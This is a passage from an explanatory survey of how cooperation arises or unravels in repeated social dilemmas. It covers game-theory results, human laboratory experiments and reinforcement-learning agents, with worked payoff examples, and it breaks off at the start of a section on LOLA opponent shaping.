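A threat must also be credible, meaning that the players would want to carry it out after a defection. Grim trigger is credible in the prisoner's dilemma because mutual defection is an equilibrium of the stage game, so no player gains by abandoning the punishment alone. For games where punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, stronger versions of the theorem use strategies that reward players for punishing. With three or more players, these versions need an extra condition on the payoffs.

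Above the threshold, the future loss from defecting outweighs the immediate gain. A selfish player who defects against grim trigger there has made a mistake by their own standard, and better reasoning should correct it. Below the threshold, defecting is not a mistake, so the view predicts that better reasoners will cooperate more than others only above it, not that they will be kinder in general.

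### Too many equilibria

The folk theorem shows that good outcomes can be equilibria, but not that players will reach them. Constant defection remains an equilibrium however large δ is, and some unequal arrangements are also equilibria when δ is high enough. Suppose one player cooperates in every round and the other in only three rounds out of four. They average 1.5 and 2.25 points a round. Both would get only 1 from constant defection, so the threat of ending all cooperation can sustain this arrangement.

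Which equilibrium the players reach depends on what they expect of each other. Take two players at δ = 0.8 who each choose between grim trigger and always defecting. Two grim-trigger players earn 10 points each and two defectors earn 5 each. If the two strategies meet, the defector earns 7 and the other player 4. Let p be the probability that the partner plays grim trigger. Playing grim trigger is the better choice when

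10p + 4(1 − p) > 7p + 5(1 − p)

or when p is above 1/4. A player thus needs to believe that there is more than a 25% chance of meeting a conditional cooperator. Working through the payoffs reveals this required belief, but not whether the partner meets it. Two excellent reasoners who both expect defection will both defect, and both will turn out to be right.

### When everybody knows the last round

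Backward induction is a harder problem for the view, because it shows how foresight can lead players to defect. Suppose two players know that they will play exactly three rounds. In round 3 they have no later rounds to consider, so both defect and earn 1 point. In round 2 they know that round 3 will bring them 1 point each whatever they do now. That adds 1 to every payoff without changing which move is best, so they defect again. In round 1 the later rounds add 2 to every payoff, and both defect for the same reason.

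| Round | Both cooperate | Cooperate alone | Defect alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2, with the point from round 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 1, with the points from rounds 2 and 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

In each row, defecting earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Both players therefore defect throughout and finish with 3 points instead of a possible 6. The same argument works for a thousand rounds. More elaborate strategies do not help either, because, as *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* notes, all Nash equilibria of the finite game lead to defection at every stage.

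A player who thinks one step ahead defects only in the last round, and one who thinks two steps ahead also defects in the round before it. Each further step of reasoning removes another round of cooperation. But the argument requires each player to be sure that the other is rational and selfish, sure that the other is sure of this, and so on, with more layers of certainty the longer the game.

### Cooperation from a small doubt

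*Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that cooperation can return when players are unsure about each other's options, motives or behaviour. In the best-known version, one player has a small chance of being someone who simply plays tit-for-tat. The arithmetic is shorter if that player uses grim trigger instead.

Two players, Ann and Ben, have n rounds left, and neither has defected yet. Ann is rational and selfish, and Ben knows it. Ann thinks Ben is probably the same, but assigns a small probability p to his being a stubborn type who always plays grim trigger.

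If Ann defects now, she earns at most 3 points in this round and 1 in each later round, or n + 2 altogether. A stubborn Ben will punish her until the end, and a rational Ben has no reason to resume cooperation. If she instead cooperates until Ben defects, she earns 2n against a stubborn Ben. Against a rational Ben, the worst outcome is that he defects immediately, which gives her nothing in this round and 1 in each later one, or n − 1. Her expected payoff from cooperating is therefore at least

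2np + (n − 1)(1 − p) = n − 1 + p(n + 1)

This is more than n + 2 whenever p(n + 1) > 3. If p is 10%, Ann will not defect first while 30 or more rounds remain.

A rational Ben can work this out too. If he defects, Ann learns that he is not the stubborn type, and by backward induction he gets 1 point a round from then on. He does better to imitate the stubborn type while many rounds remain. If p is 10%, both players cooperate at least until the last 32 rounds or so, whether the game has 100 rounds or 10,000.

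Neither player reasons badly here. Ann is only slightly unsure about Ben, and she sees by thinking further that this small doubt is worth acting on. Doubt about the length of the game can have a similar effect. In *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, the players fall slightly short of common knowledge of the number of rounds. Common knowledge would mean that everyone knows the number, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Falling slightly short of this is enough to allow cooperation and, more generally, to restore approximately the range of outcomes in the folk theorem.

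### Players who cannot count to the end

In a 1985 paper, Abraham Neyman kept the known last round but limited the players' memory. Each player chooses a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The machine's current state determines its move, and the other player's move determines its next state. Always defecting takes one state, while grim trigger takes two, one for cooperating and one for punishing.

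Suppose the game lasts T rounds and each machine has at least two states but fewer than T. Mutual grim trigger is then an equilibrium, even though both players know T. The only profitable deviation is to cooperate until the last round and defect there, which requires T states. A partner who keeps cooperating gives the machine the same input in every round, so if the machine returned to an earlier state, it would repeat the same loop and never reach the state in which it defects. It must therefore count the rounds by using a different state for each. A machine with T − 1 states can defect in the second-last round at the latest. With payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, this gains a point in that round and loses one in the last, so the player is no better off.

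The effect of extra capability thus depends on where the players start. With one state each, they can only cooperate in every round or defect in every round, and both will defect. A second state lets them make threats, which makes cooperation possible. With T states, a player can count to the end and gain by defecting in the last round, so mutual grim trigger is no longer an equilibrium. But Neyman also found that in long games, players who randomise can stay close to full cooperation even with many more than T states, roughly because following complicated patterns of moves leaves no states free for counting. With unlimited memory, though, backward induction applies again.

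Memory limits of this kind are unlikely to explain why people cooperate in an eight-round game, since people can easily keep track of eight rounds. The result is more useful for showing that a gain in capability can help at one level and hurt at another. A game with a constant continuation probability has no fixed last round, so extra memory does not create this risk there.

### How cooperation unravels with experience

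In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) studied how people play when they know how many rounds a game will last. They reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and ran a new one at New York University. Participants in the new experiment played 20 or 30 games of four or eight rounds, each against a randomly chosen partner. Mutual cooperation earned each player 51 points a round and mutual defection 39. A lone defector received 63 points and the cooperator 22 in the easy version, compared with 87 and 5 in the difficult version.

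The required belief, calculated as before for a choice between grim trigger and always defecting, differs greatly between the four combinations.

| Version | Required belief | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 / 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 1–15 / 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29.1% / 19.5% | 4.1% / 3.2% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49.3% / 57.1% | 7.9% / 4.0% |
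| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49.0% / 45.2% | 10.4% / 3.8% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 79.7% / 88.2% | 9.0% / 3.0% |

Longer games seem to encourage cooperation mainly because they make it more valuable, which fits the view that people respond to future gains. Many researchers had assumed that the main cause was people's difficulty reasoning back through so many rounds. Embrey and colleagues chose payoffs that gave the four-round and eight-round games in the two middle rows the same required belief. If that difficulty were the main cause, the eight-round game should have had clearly more cooperation at the start, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

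Backward induction still affected play. With experience, participants came to use threshold strategies, in which they cooperated up to a certain round as long as their partner did and defected from then on. In the easy eight-round version, the share of play that fitted such a strategy rose from 57% in the first game to 89% in the last. The best reply to a partner who will start defecting in round 5 is to start in round 4, so thresholds tend to move earlier. In that version, the most common point of breakdown after the first round moved about one round earlier for every ten games. First-round cooperation rose at the same time, because participants stopped defecting haphazardly early on. These opposing changes explain much of the conflict between earlier findings on whether experience raises or lowers cooperation.

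The unravelling can take a long time. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each participant and simulated far more games than anyone could play in a laboratory. In the easy eight-round version, some early-round cooperation remained after 1,000 games, but in the other three versions cooperation soon fell below 10%. In *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar (1989) had found a similar pattern in evolutionary simulations, where partial cooperation could flourish for long periods before cooperation eventually died out.

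### Grouping people by a reasoning test

Embrey and colleagues did not group people by reasoning ability, which is different from experience. In 2008, Garett Jones had looked for a link between ability and cooperation by comparing repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments at different universities. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) report in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that he found cooperation was 5 to 8 percent higher for every additional 100 points in a university's average score on the SAT (an American admissions test). They point out that students at those universities differed in many other ways, any of which could explain the correlation.

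Their own experiment, published in a journal in 2019, is a more direct test. On the first day, participants took a Raven test, which involves completing visual patterns. In the main comparison, the researchers split them at roughly the median score and invited the two halves to separate sessions about two days later, without telling them why. The participants then played repeated games for 30 to 45 minutes, with a new random partner for each one.

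In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earned each player 48 points and mutual defection 25, while a lone defector received 50 and a lone cooperator 12. With a continuation probability of 0.75, the 66 people in the high-scoring sessions and the 64 in the low-scoring sessions cooperated at similar rates at first, but the rate rose to between 80% and 90% in the high-scoring sessions and stayed around 40% in the others. Proto and colleagues estimate average payoffs of 46.3 points a round in the high-scoring sessions and 33.0 in the low-scoring sessions, based on the strategies people seemed to be using in their last five games. These payoffs correspond to efficiencies of 0.92 and 0.35.

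They ran other games to find out when ability matters. In the stag hunt, two players who both choose stag get 48 each, a player who chooses hare gets 25 regardless, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. In the battle of the sexes, one player earns 48 and the other 25 if they coordinate, and both earn nothing if they don't. Each prefers a different way to coordinate, so the fair solution is to take turns. A modified version adds a compromise that gives each player 48, but either player can deviate to get 52 and leave the other with 12. If both deviate, they get 10 each.

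| Game | Continuation probability | Immediate gain from breaking the cooperative pattern | Difference between high- and low-scoring groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.75 | 2 points | Much more cooperation in the high-scoring groups |
| Battle of the sexes with compromise | 0.75 | 4 points | More compromise in the high-scoring groups |
| Stag hunt | 0.75 | None | None of note |
| Battle of the sexes | 0.75 | None | Similar payoffs, but more turn-taking in the high-scoring groups |
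| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.5 | 2 points | Little, apart from one high-scoring session |

At the higher continuation probability, 0.75, ability made a large difference only where players had to give up an immediate gain to protect later ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects on a cooperating partner gains 2 points and can expect to lose 23 in each of three later rounds, or 69 altogether. People in the low-scoring groups still defected more often after a round of mutual cooperation. The difference in any one round was small, but each defection invited retaliation, and the effects built up over the session. Proto and colleagues compare this to goal neglect, in which people can state a rule correctly but fail to apply it.

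The low-scoring groups also chose less profitable strategies. About 44% of their play in the last five games matched always defecting, which earned 29.0 points a round against the people in those sessions, while conditional cooperation would have earned 36.4. This is good evidence for the view, because the defectors would have gained by switching even if nobody else had changed. Faster players played more games in the time available, but a clear gap remained between the groups after equal numbers of games.

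A difference in attitude is a less likely explanation. The groups started out alike, and they gave similar answers when asked whether cooperating was right or made them feel nice. People high in agreeableness, a personality trait that includes trust and altruism, cooperated more at first, but this difference faded. In the high-scoring groups, people chose to cooperate faster than they chose to defect. Rand and colleagues associated fast cooperation with intuition, but here cooperation seems to have become the default only after people learned that it paid.

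The prisoner's dilemma at a continuation probability of 0.5 fits the view less well than it first appears to. It shows that high scorers do not cooperate unconditionally. But cooperation was still an equilibrium, since these payoffs require a continuation probability of only 0.08. For cooperation to be worthwhile, a player must believe there is at least a 38% chance that their partner will cooperate conditionally, up from 16% at a continuation probability of 0.75. About 40% of play in the high-scoring groups fitted conditional cooperation, which put them almost exactly at the tipping point. Cooperating conditionally earned 30.2 points and always defecting earned 30.0, while mutual cooperation would have earned each player 48. High reasoning scores did not get the groups out of a poor outcome that the folk theorem allows but does not require.

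The experiment has other limits. People in a session influence one another, and the main comparison included only four high-scoring and four low-scoring sessions, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 130 independent participants. Better reasoners may also cooperate less than others when players can foresee the end of the game. Proto and colleagues cite a 2009 study of the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop the game or let a shared prize grow. People with more training or skill in backward induction played closer to the theoretical prediction, which is to stop immediately.

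### Mixing high and low scorers

Outside the laboratory, people rarely meet only partners of similar ability. *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) therefore compared sessions that grouped people by intelligence score with sessions that mixed them, using the same prisoner's dilemma with a continuation probability of 0.75 and 214 participants in Heidelberg. Over the first 20 games, people in the low-scoring sessions earned about 5.6 points a round less than those in the mixed sessions, while those in the high-scoring sessions earned about 2.5 more. After that, the high-scoring sessions lost their lead, but the low-scoring sessions remained behind.

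Mixing high and low scorers helped the low scorers more than it hurt the high scorers, and it raised average earnings. The human high scorers seem to have taught their partners to cooperate, partly by being strict. After cooperating with a partner who defected, they were less likely to cooperate again than high scorers who played only with each other. In Li and Shirado's mixed groups, by contrast, the reasoning model o1 drew GPT-4o towards free-riding.

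Proto and colleagues explain this strictness with a model in which players sometimes misapply their own strategies. If each of two players slips in 5% of rounds, they have only about a 66% chance of getting through four rounds without a slip. Conditional cooperators then spend more time punishing each other, which shrinks their advantage over players who always defect. In the model, more frequent errors favour strategies that return to cooperation more slowly or never cooperate. How well a player carries out a plan therefore affects which strategies are worthwhile for everyone else.

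*Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, by Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, found that revealing players' intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players placed less trust in less able partners. Such distrust can be reasonable when a partner is likely to make mistakes, but it also makes it harder to reach the level of trust that cooperation needs.

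## The view that cooperation depends on training: agents that learn independently

Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning need not think ahead. An independent learner learns from its own rewards and treats the other agents as part of its environment. Li and Shirado contrast their own finding about language models with three studies in which learning agents came to cooperate in social dilemmas. In this line of research, the outcome depends less on how capable the agents are than on how they learn, what they remember and what they are rewarded for.

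### Learning without memory

Many of these studies use Q-learning. The algorithm keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each round it moves the estimate for the chosen action towards what has just happened:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the situation that follows, and the "max" term is the highest estimate for any action there. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each update moves the estimate. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count and plays the same mathematical role as the continuation probability. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it explores by trying another action.

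Suppose two such learners play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 and don't remember earlier rounds, so every round looks the same to them. Each has only two estimates, Q(C) for cooperating and Q(D) for defecting. The "max" term is the same whichever action the learner took, so future payoffs give it no reason to cooperate. The actions differ only in their immediate payoff, which is one point higher for defecting whatever the other learner does.

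The table shows two learners, A and B, that start out cooperating. α is 0.5 and γ is 0 to keep the numbers small. In round 1, A explores by defecting. After that, both always take the action with the higher estimate.

| Round | Moves (A, B) | Payoffs (A, B) | A's Q(C) and Q(D) | B's Q(C) and Q(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 2 and 1.5 | 2 and 1.5 |
| 1 | D, C | 3, 0 | 2 and 2.25 | 1 and 1.5 |
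| 2 | D, D | 1, 1 | 2 and 1.63 | 1 and 1.25 |
| 3 | C, D | 0, 3 | 1 and 1.63 | 1 and 2.13 |
| 4 | D, D | 1, 1 | 1 and 1.31 | 1 and 1.56 |
| 5 | D, D | 1, 1 | 1 and 1.16 | 1 and 1.28 |

A single experiment with defecting ends cooperation, because A learns that defecting is rewarded and B learns that cooperating is not. When A goes back to cooperating in round 3, B defects and A gets nothing. Both learners' estimates for defecting then fall towards 1 but stay above their estimates for cooperating. If one learner tries cooperating again, it earns 0 and its estimate for cooperating falls further. Cooperation could return only if both tried cooperating in the same round.

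The drift is not inevitable. With γ at 0.8 and starting estimates of 10 and 9.5, the same first move leads to the same moves for five rounds, but in round 6 both learners happen to switch back to cooperating, and each earns 2. Such coincidences can keep memoryless learners partly cooperative. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier theory on an averaged version of the algorithm. Constant defection is always a resting point of the learning process, and cooperating never has the higher estimate at a resting point. For some payoffs and exploration rates, there is also a resting point where the two estimates are equal and the agents cooperate some of the time. Bertrand and colleagues treat this partial cooperation as an artefact of having no memory, since no threat sustains it.

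### What memory of the last round adds

A learner that remembers the last round distinguishes four situations: both agents cooperated, both defected, only the learner cooperated, or only the other agent did. For each situation, it keeps one estimate for cooperating and one for defecting. Its current move helps determine the next situation, so the "max" term can differ between cooperating and defecting.

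Suppose a learner with γ = 0.8 has a partner that plays grim trigger. After mutual cooperation, the learner's estimate of the value of cooperating again settles at 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 10. Its estimate for defecting settles at 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, because the situation that follows a defection is worth only 5. These values match the earlier grim-trigger totals, but the learner reaches them by trial and error, without any concept of a threat.

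Independent learning works if the partner's strategy stays fixed. In an early experiment, Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had a variety of Q-learners play against tit-for-tat, and all of them learned to play optimally. Playing against another Q-learner was harder, because each learner's behaviour kept changing while the other was learning from it. The agents that did best had longer histories, explored for longer and stored their estimates in a simple lookup table rather than a recurrent neural network, even though such a network can in theory retain information from any point in the past.

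### When two copies learn to cooperate

Bertrand and colleagues prove that Q-learners with a one-round memory can move from constant defection to cooperation. Their proof covers self-play, in which an agent plays against a copy of itself and both use the same table of estimates. In this setting, only always defecting, grim trigger and Pavlov can be stable end points, which rules out tit-for-tat.

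Pavlov cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. When one of two Pavlov players defects, both defect in the next round and then both return to cooperating. The punishment lasts only one round, so it has to be severe enough. Write T for the payoff from defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection. A defector gets T now and P in the next round, instead of R in both. Defecting does not pay when

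R + γR > T + γP, or γ > (T − R) / (R − P)

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, or Axelrod's 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold for γ is 1. Since γ is always below 1, two Pavlov learners could never settle on cooperation in either game. In the prisoner's dilemma that Proto and colleagues gave to people, the threshold is only 2/23, or about 0.09. Grim trigger remains possible with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, but the proof doesn't show that learners will find it, and a single exploratory defection would end cooperation between two players who use it.

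Payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 lower the threshold to 1/2, so the steps of the proof can be followed. Let γ be 0.6, and suppose both copies begin by defecting in every situation. Constant defection is then worth 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5, and constant cooperation is worth 7.5. Suppose the estimates after mutual defection are 5 for defecting and 4 for cooperating, and the estimates after mutual cooperation are 7 for defecting and 6 for cooperating.

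1. Both copies defect round after round, and the estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls from 5 towards its true value of 2.5. Once it drops below 4, both switch to cooperating in that situation.
2. They now cooperate after mutual defection but still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 7 towards 4.375. Once it drops below 6, both switch to cooperating there too.
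3. Both now play Pavlov and cooperate in every round. The estimate for cooperating rises from 6 towards 7.5, so nothing pulls them away.

The mechanism depends on optimistic starting estimates. The copies' untested estimate of 4 for cooperating after mutual defection is more than constant defection is worth, so as they keep defecting, their estimate for defection eventually falls below 4 and they try cooperating. If the estimate for cooperating had started at 2, they would have defected forever. Bertrand and colleagues state exact bounds on the starting estimates and show in simulations that agents fail to learn Pavlov when the estimates violate any one of them.

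With random exploration, the result holds with high probability if the learning and exploration rates are small enough. Bertrand and colleagues ran each combination of the two rates 100 times for 2,000 rounds, and no run reached cooperation when the exploration rate ε was 0.2. In their theorem, they also count stopping at the alternating pattern in step 2 as success. Two players who alternate like this cooperate half the time and reach an efficiency of only 0.5.

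Bertrand and colleagues also replaced the table with a small neural network. They first trained it against an opponent that moved at random, which taught it to defect, and then let it play itself while exploration gradually declined. It arrived at Pavlov after about 6,000 iterations. The result therefore still depends on self-play, but not on starting estimates chosen by hand. Bertrand and colleagues note that in earlier simulations with separate learners, the agents switched between strategies but played Pavlov most of the time.

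### Changing how agents update

Two learners that change at the same time give each other misleading feedback. In the table above, A earned 3 points by defecting in round 1 only because B had not yet reacted. Munoz de Cote, Lazaric and Restelli (2006), in *Learning to cooperate in multi-agent social dilemmas*, the first of the three studies that Li and Shirado cite, proposed two changes to Q-learning to deal with this:

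- Under Change and Keep, an agent that switches to a new action does not update its estimates straight away. It repeats the action and learns only from the next reward, after the others have had time to respond.
- Under Change or Learn Fast, an agent learns slowly when its rewards differ from what it expected, which suggests that the others are changing, and quickly when rewards are steady.

The game is a version of the public goods game. Do, Gill and Moreno González, in *Beyond Selfishness*, reproduced one of the main experiments with three agents that could each contribute between zero and three units. The payoff to each agent is

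payoff = (average contribution − k × own contribution) / (M (1 − k))

where M is the maximum contribution, here 3, and k sets the cost of contributing, here 2/3. An agent that contributes one more unit lowers its own payoff by 1/3 and raises each of the other two payoffs by 1/3. If nobody contributes, everyone gets 0, and if everyone contributes the maximum, everyone gets 1. The average payoff therefore equals efficiency as defined earlier. A lone free-rider gets 2 while the others contribute fully, so grim trigger needs a discount factor of at least 1/2. Do and colleagues used 0.95, well above the threshold.

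Do and colleagues ran 100 trials of 200,000 rounds for each setting. Ordinary Q-learning earned more at low learning rates than at high ones but took much longer to settle. Change and Keep earned more than ordinary Q-learning across the learning rates tested, and at the lowest rate, 0.1, it came close to full cooperation. Change or Learn Fast settled faster than ordinary Q-learning but did not reliably reach full cooperation, a weaker result than the one in the original paper. Combining the two rules gave the best balance of speed and payoff. They did not test the differences statistically, so the ranking is less certain than one might expect from the number of trials.

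All these agents also started out optimistic, with estimates of 20, the value of permanent full cooperation at a discount factor of 0.95. Jacob Crandall, first author of the 2018 study that Li and Shirado cite, had earlier worked with Goodrich on a learner that balances playing the best response to others, being cautious, and being optimistic (Crandall and Goodrich, 2010). They found that such an agent can learn to make good compromises in repeated games and so earn high payoffs. In each case the agents still pursue their own rewards, but the designer's choice of learning rule or starting point steers them away from the poor equilibrium.

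### Larger networks in Gathering and Wolfpack

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) varied the agents' capacity while holding the game and the learning rule fixed, which none of the experiments above did. They found that greater capacity led to more defection in one game and less in another.

In a sequential social dilemma, cooperation is a way of behaving over many steps rather than a single move. Leibo and colleagues built two such games on a grid, each for two independent learners that saw only the part of the grid near them. In Gathering, players collect apples, which are worth 1 point each and grow back after a delay. Players can also fire a beam. Two hits remove the other player for a while, which earns nothing directly but leaves all the apples to the shooter. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches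 it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are within that distance.

Defecting means firing often in Gathering and hunting alone in Wolfpack. To check that the games were social dilemmas, Leibo and colleagues trained cooperative and defecting agents under different conditions, paired them in every combination and recorded their payoffs. Most of the social dilemmas they found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. Wolfpack produced prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and games of chicken. In chicken, the worst outcome is for both players to defect.

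Agents in Gathering fired more when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for longer. When apples were plentiful, they learned to "peacefully coexist", as DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation* puts it. In the other game, wolves hunted together more often when the group reward was larger and when a partner could stand further away and still share it.

Leibo and colleagues then changed the agents themselves:

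| Change to the agents | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| More weight on future rewards | More | More |
| A larger store of past experience to learn from | Less | Less |
| A larger neural network | More | Less |

Leibo and colleagues suggest that network size may be seen as an agent's cognitive capacity. They explain that a larger network makes the harder behaviour easier to learn, which has opposite effects in the two games. Defecting is harder in Gathering, where a player can collect apples peacefully while almost ignoring the other player but needs skill to aim the beam at a moving rival. Cooperating is harder in Wolfpack, where a wolf can hunt alone without paying attention to its partner but hunting together requires coordination.

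This result undermines any general claim that more capable agents cooperate more, or that they cooperate less. It also suggests that some weaker agents may cooperate because of their limited ability. A small network that leaves its rival alone in Gathering may lack the skill to attack, much as Llama may have contributed generously to a common pot partly because it miscalculated its own return.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma seems closer to Wolfpack in this respect. Cooperating and defecting are equally easy in a single round, but a rule such as grim trigger requires memory of what the partner did, while always defecting does not. Extra capacity should then help agents learn to cooperate conditionally, though Leibo and colleagues did not test this. The advantage would not extend to games with a known last round, where extra memory also lets players count down to it.

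In the folk theorem, players who care more about the future find it easier to sustain cooperation, but in both of these games the more patient agents defected more. Leibo and colleagues think this happens in Gathering because the reward for defecting comes late. An agent has to spend time hitting its rival before it can collect the apples alone. When apples were very abundant, even patient agents did not learn to attack, because one player could not have collected them all anyway.

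Leibo and colleagues tested the effect of network size by comparing only two sizes in two games. They measured how often agents fired or hunted alone, not how much the pair earned, so the experiment doesn't directly show how network size affects collective welfare. They say their agents can model only the part of cooperation that comes from habit, not deliberation. The agents also don't reason about each other's learning, a restriction that opponent-shaping methods remove.

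### Whom agents meet and what they know about them

In a larger population, who plays whom also affects what independent learners end up doing. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) placed 32 Q-learning agents on networks, where they played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours for 100,000 rounds. Each agent used a small neural network and saw only its current opponent's last action. The payoffs favoured cooperation, since an agent that was helped gained five times what the helper gave up.

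Denser networks led to more mutual defection. When Son and colleagues linked each pair of agents at random with a fixed probability, most populations ended in complete mutual defection once that probability exceeded 0.2. Mutual defection was also more common in networks with shorter paths, meaning fewer steps from one agent to another. Denser networks usually have shorter paths, but one type of network helps to separate the two effects. It starts with four links per agent, mostly between close neighbours, and then redirects some of them at random. This shortens paths without changing the number of links, and mutual defection still increased. Redirecting links also breaks up tight groups of neighbours, so path length may not be the only cause.

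Letting agents choose their partners made cooperation more common, even though every agent could reach every other. Son and colleagues attribute this to each agent facing a less varied set of opponents. When agents choosing partners saw only an opponent's last action, also showing them its identity reduced mutual cooperation to below 30% of interactions. Defecting agents could then pick out those that always cooperated and avoid those that retaliated. When agents saw the last five or ten actions, mutual cooperation was above 50% even with identities shown, and the difference from populations without identities was no longer statistically clear.

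Extra information can therefore help exploiters before it helps anyone else. In Wolfpack, agents with greater capacity could use it to coordinate, but in these populations, being able to recognise individuals at first made it easier to find victims.

### Changing the rewards

Designers can also change what the agents are trying to maximise. A game's selfishness level measures how large a change it requires, and Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024) apply this measure to games of this kind in *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*. If each player receives its own payoff plus a weight w times the group's total payoff, the selfishness level is the smallest w at which the best outcome for the group becomes a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating with a cooperator yields 2 + 4w and defecting yields 3 + 3w, so w must be at least 1. In Li and Shirado's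 public goods game, a player who contributes loses 50 points and raises the total by 100, so a weight of 1/2 is enough.

Inequity aversion uses comparisons with others instead of the group total. An agent loses some reward when it earns more or less than others. In the same prisoner's dilemma, let b be the reward an agent loses for each point it is ahead. A lone defector is 3 points ahead and receives 3 − 3b, which is less than the 2 points from mutual cooperation if b is above 1/3. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium even in a single round, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. But the agents can still get stuck in mutual defection, which is a worse equilibrium, because a lone cooperator still receives nothing and may lose more for being behind.

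In other methods, the agents reward or penalise each other. With learned incentives, each agent learns what rewards to give others for their actions. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) found that one such method, LIO, achieved high cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma but failed after they rescaled all the payoffs. The game was still a prisoner's dilemma, but the incentives LIO had learned were the wrong size for the new payoffs. Inequity aversion failed at both scales in their example, and they describe it as needing careful tuning.

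The problem is clearest with incentives of a fixed size. In a scheme called MATE, agents exchange tokens that must be worth at least the larger of two amounts: what a player loses by cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too, and a third of what it gains by defecting against a cooperator. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a token worth 1 point is enough. If all the payoffs are ten times as large, the token must be worth 10.

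Altmann and colleagues propose DRIVE, a method that adjusts incentives automatically. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected announces its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its recent average reward minus the announced reward. The announcer adds the lowest reply to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts its own reply from the reward it received. Suppose one player defects and gets 3, while the other cooperates and has been averaging 0. The reply is −3, so the defector ends with 0 and the cooperator with 3. Mutual cooperation still gives each player 2, and mutual defection 1. Cooperating now gives a player 2 points more than defecting, whatever the other does. Multiplying all payoffs by ten also multiplies the reply by ten, so the incentive stays in proportion to the payoffs.

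Altmann and colleagues also report that DRIVE maintained cooperation in more complex sequential dilemmas while rewards changed. They claim to prove only that the new rewards favour cooperation, not that learning will always converge on it.

Agents trained with these methods learn from the altered reward instead of their own payoff, so their cooperation doesn't show that self-interested agents would cooperate in the original game. In the DRIVE example, a player who cared only about the original payoff would ignore the reply and keep the 3 points. Designers who control every agent can prevent this, but independent owners would each have a reason to train an agent that leaves the scheme. If an outside party enforced the transfers, the agents could remain selfish, but they would be playing a game with different rules.

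## Training agents to take other agents' learning into account

An agent's behavior affects what its partner learns, but an independent learner ignores this influence. If defecting earns an extra point now but teaches the partner to defect for the next thousand rounds, the independent learner considers only the extra point. Opponent shaping is learning that takes this influence into account. It can lead selfish agents to cooperate, since each does better when its partner learns to cooperate, but it can also make them better at exploiting a partner.

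### The LOLA update

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed an early method of this kind, known as LOLA. Each agent has a policy, a rule for choosing actions, which depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of two agents, and V₁ and V₂ their expected total payoffs. Each payoff depends on both agents' parameters. An independent learner changes its parameters by

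change in θ₁ = δ × ∂V₁/∂θ₁

The derivative is the rate at which V₁ rises as θ₁ increases while θ₂ stays fixed, and δ is the size of the learning step.

A LOLA agent instead tries to maximise its payoff after the partner's next learning step, Δθ₂. If that step is small, a first-order expansion gives

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ × ∂V₁/∂θ₂

LOLA assumes that the partner is an independent learner with step size η, so that

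Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂

Substituting this into the expansion and differentiating with respect to θ₁ gives the LOLA update:

change in θ₁ = δ × [∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂]

The first term in the brackets is the same as the independent learner's. The second is the shaping term, which multiplies agent 1's gain from a change in agent 2's policy by the effect of agent 1's policy on the direction in which agent 2 learns. With many parameters, the derivatives become vectors and a matrix, but the logic is the same. Full differentiation would also produce a third term, because ∂V₁/∂θ₂ depends on θ₁. Foerster and colleagues drop this term to concentrate on shaping, but later work restored it.

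### How the shaping term produces tit-for-tat

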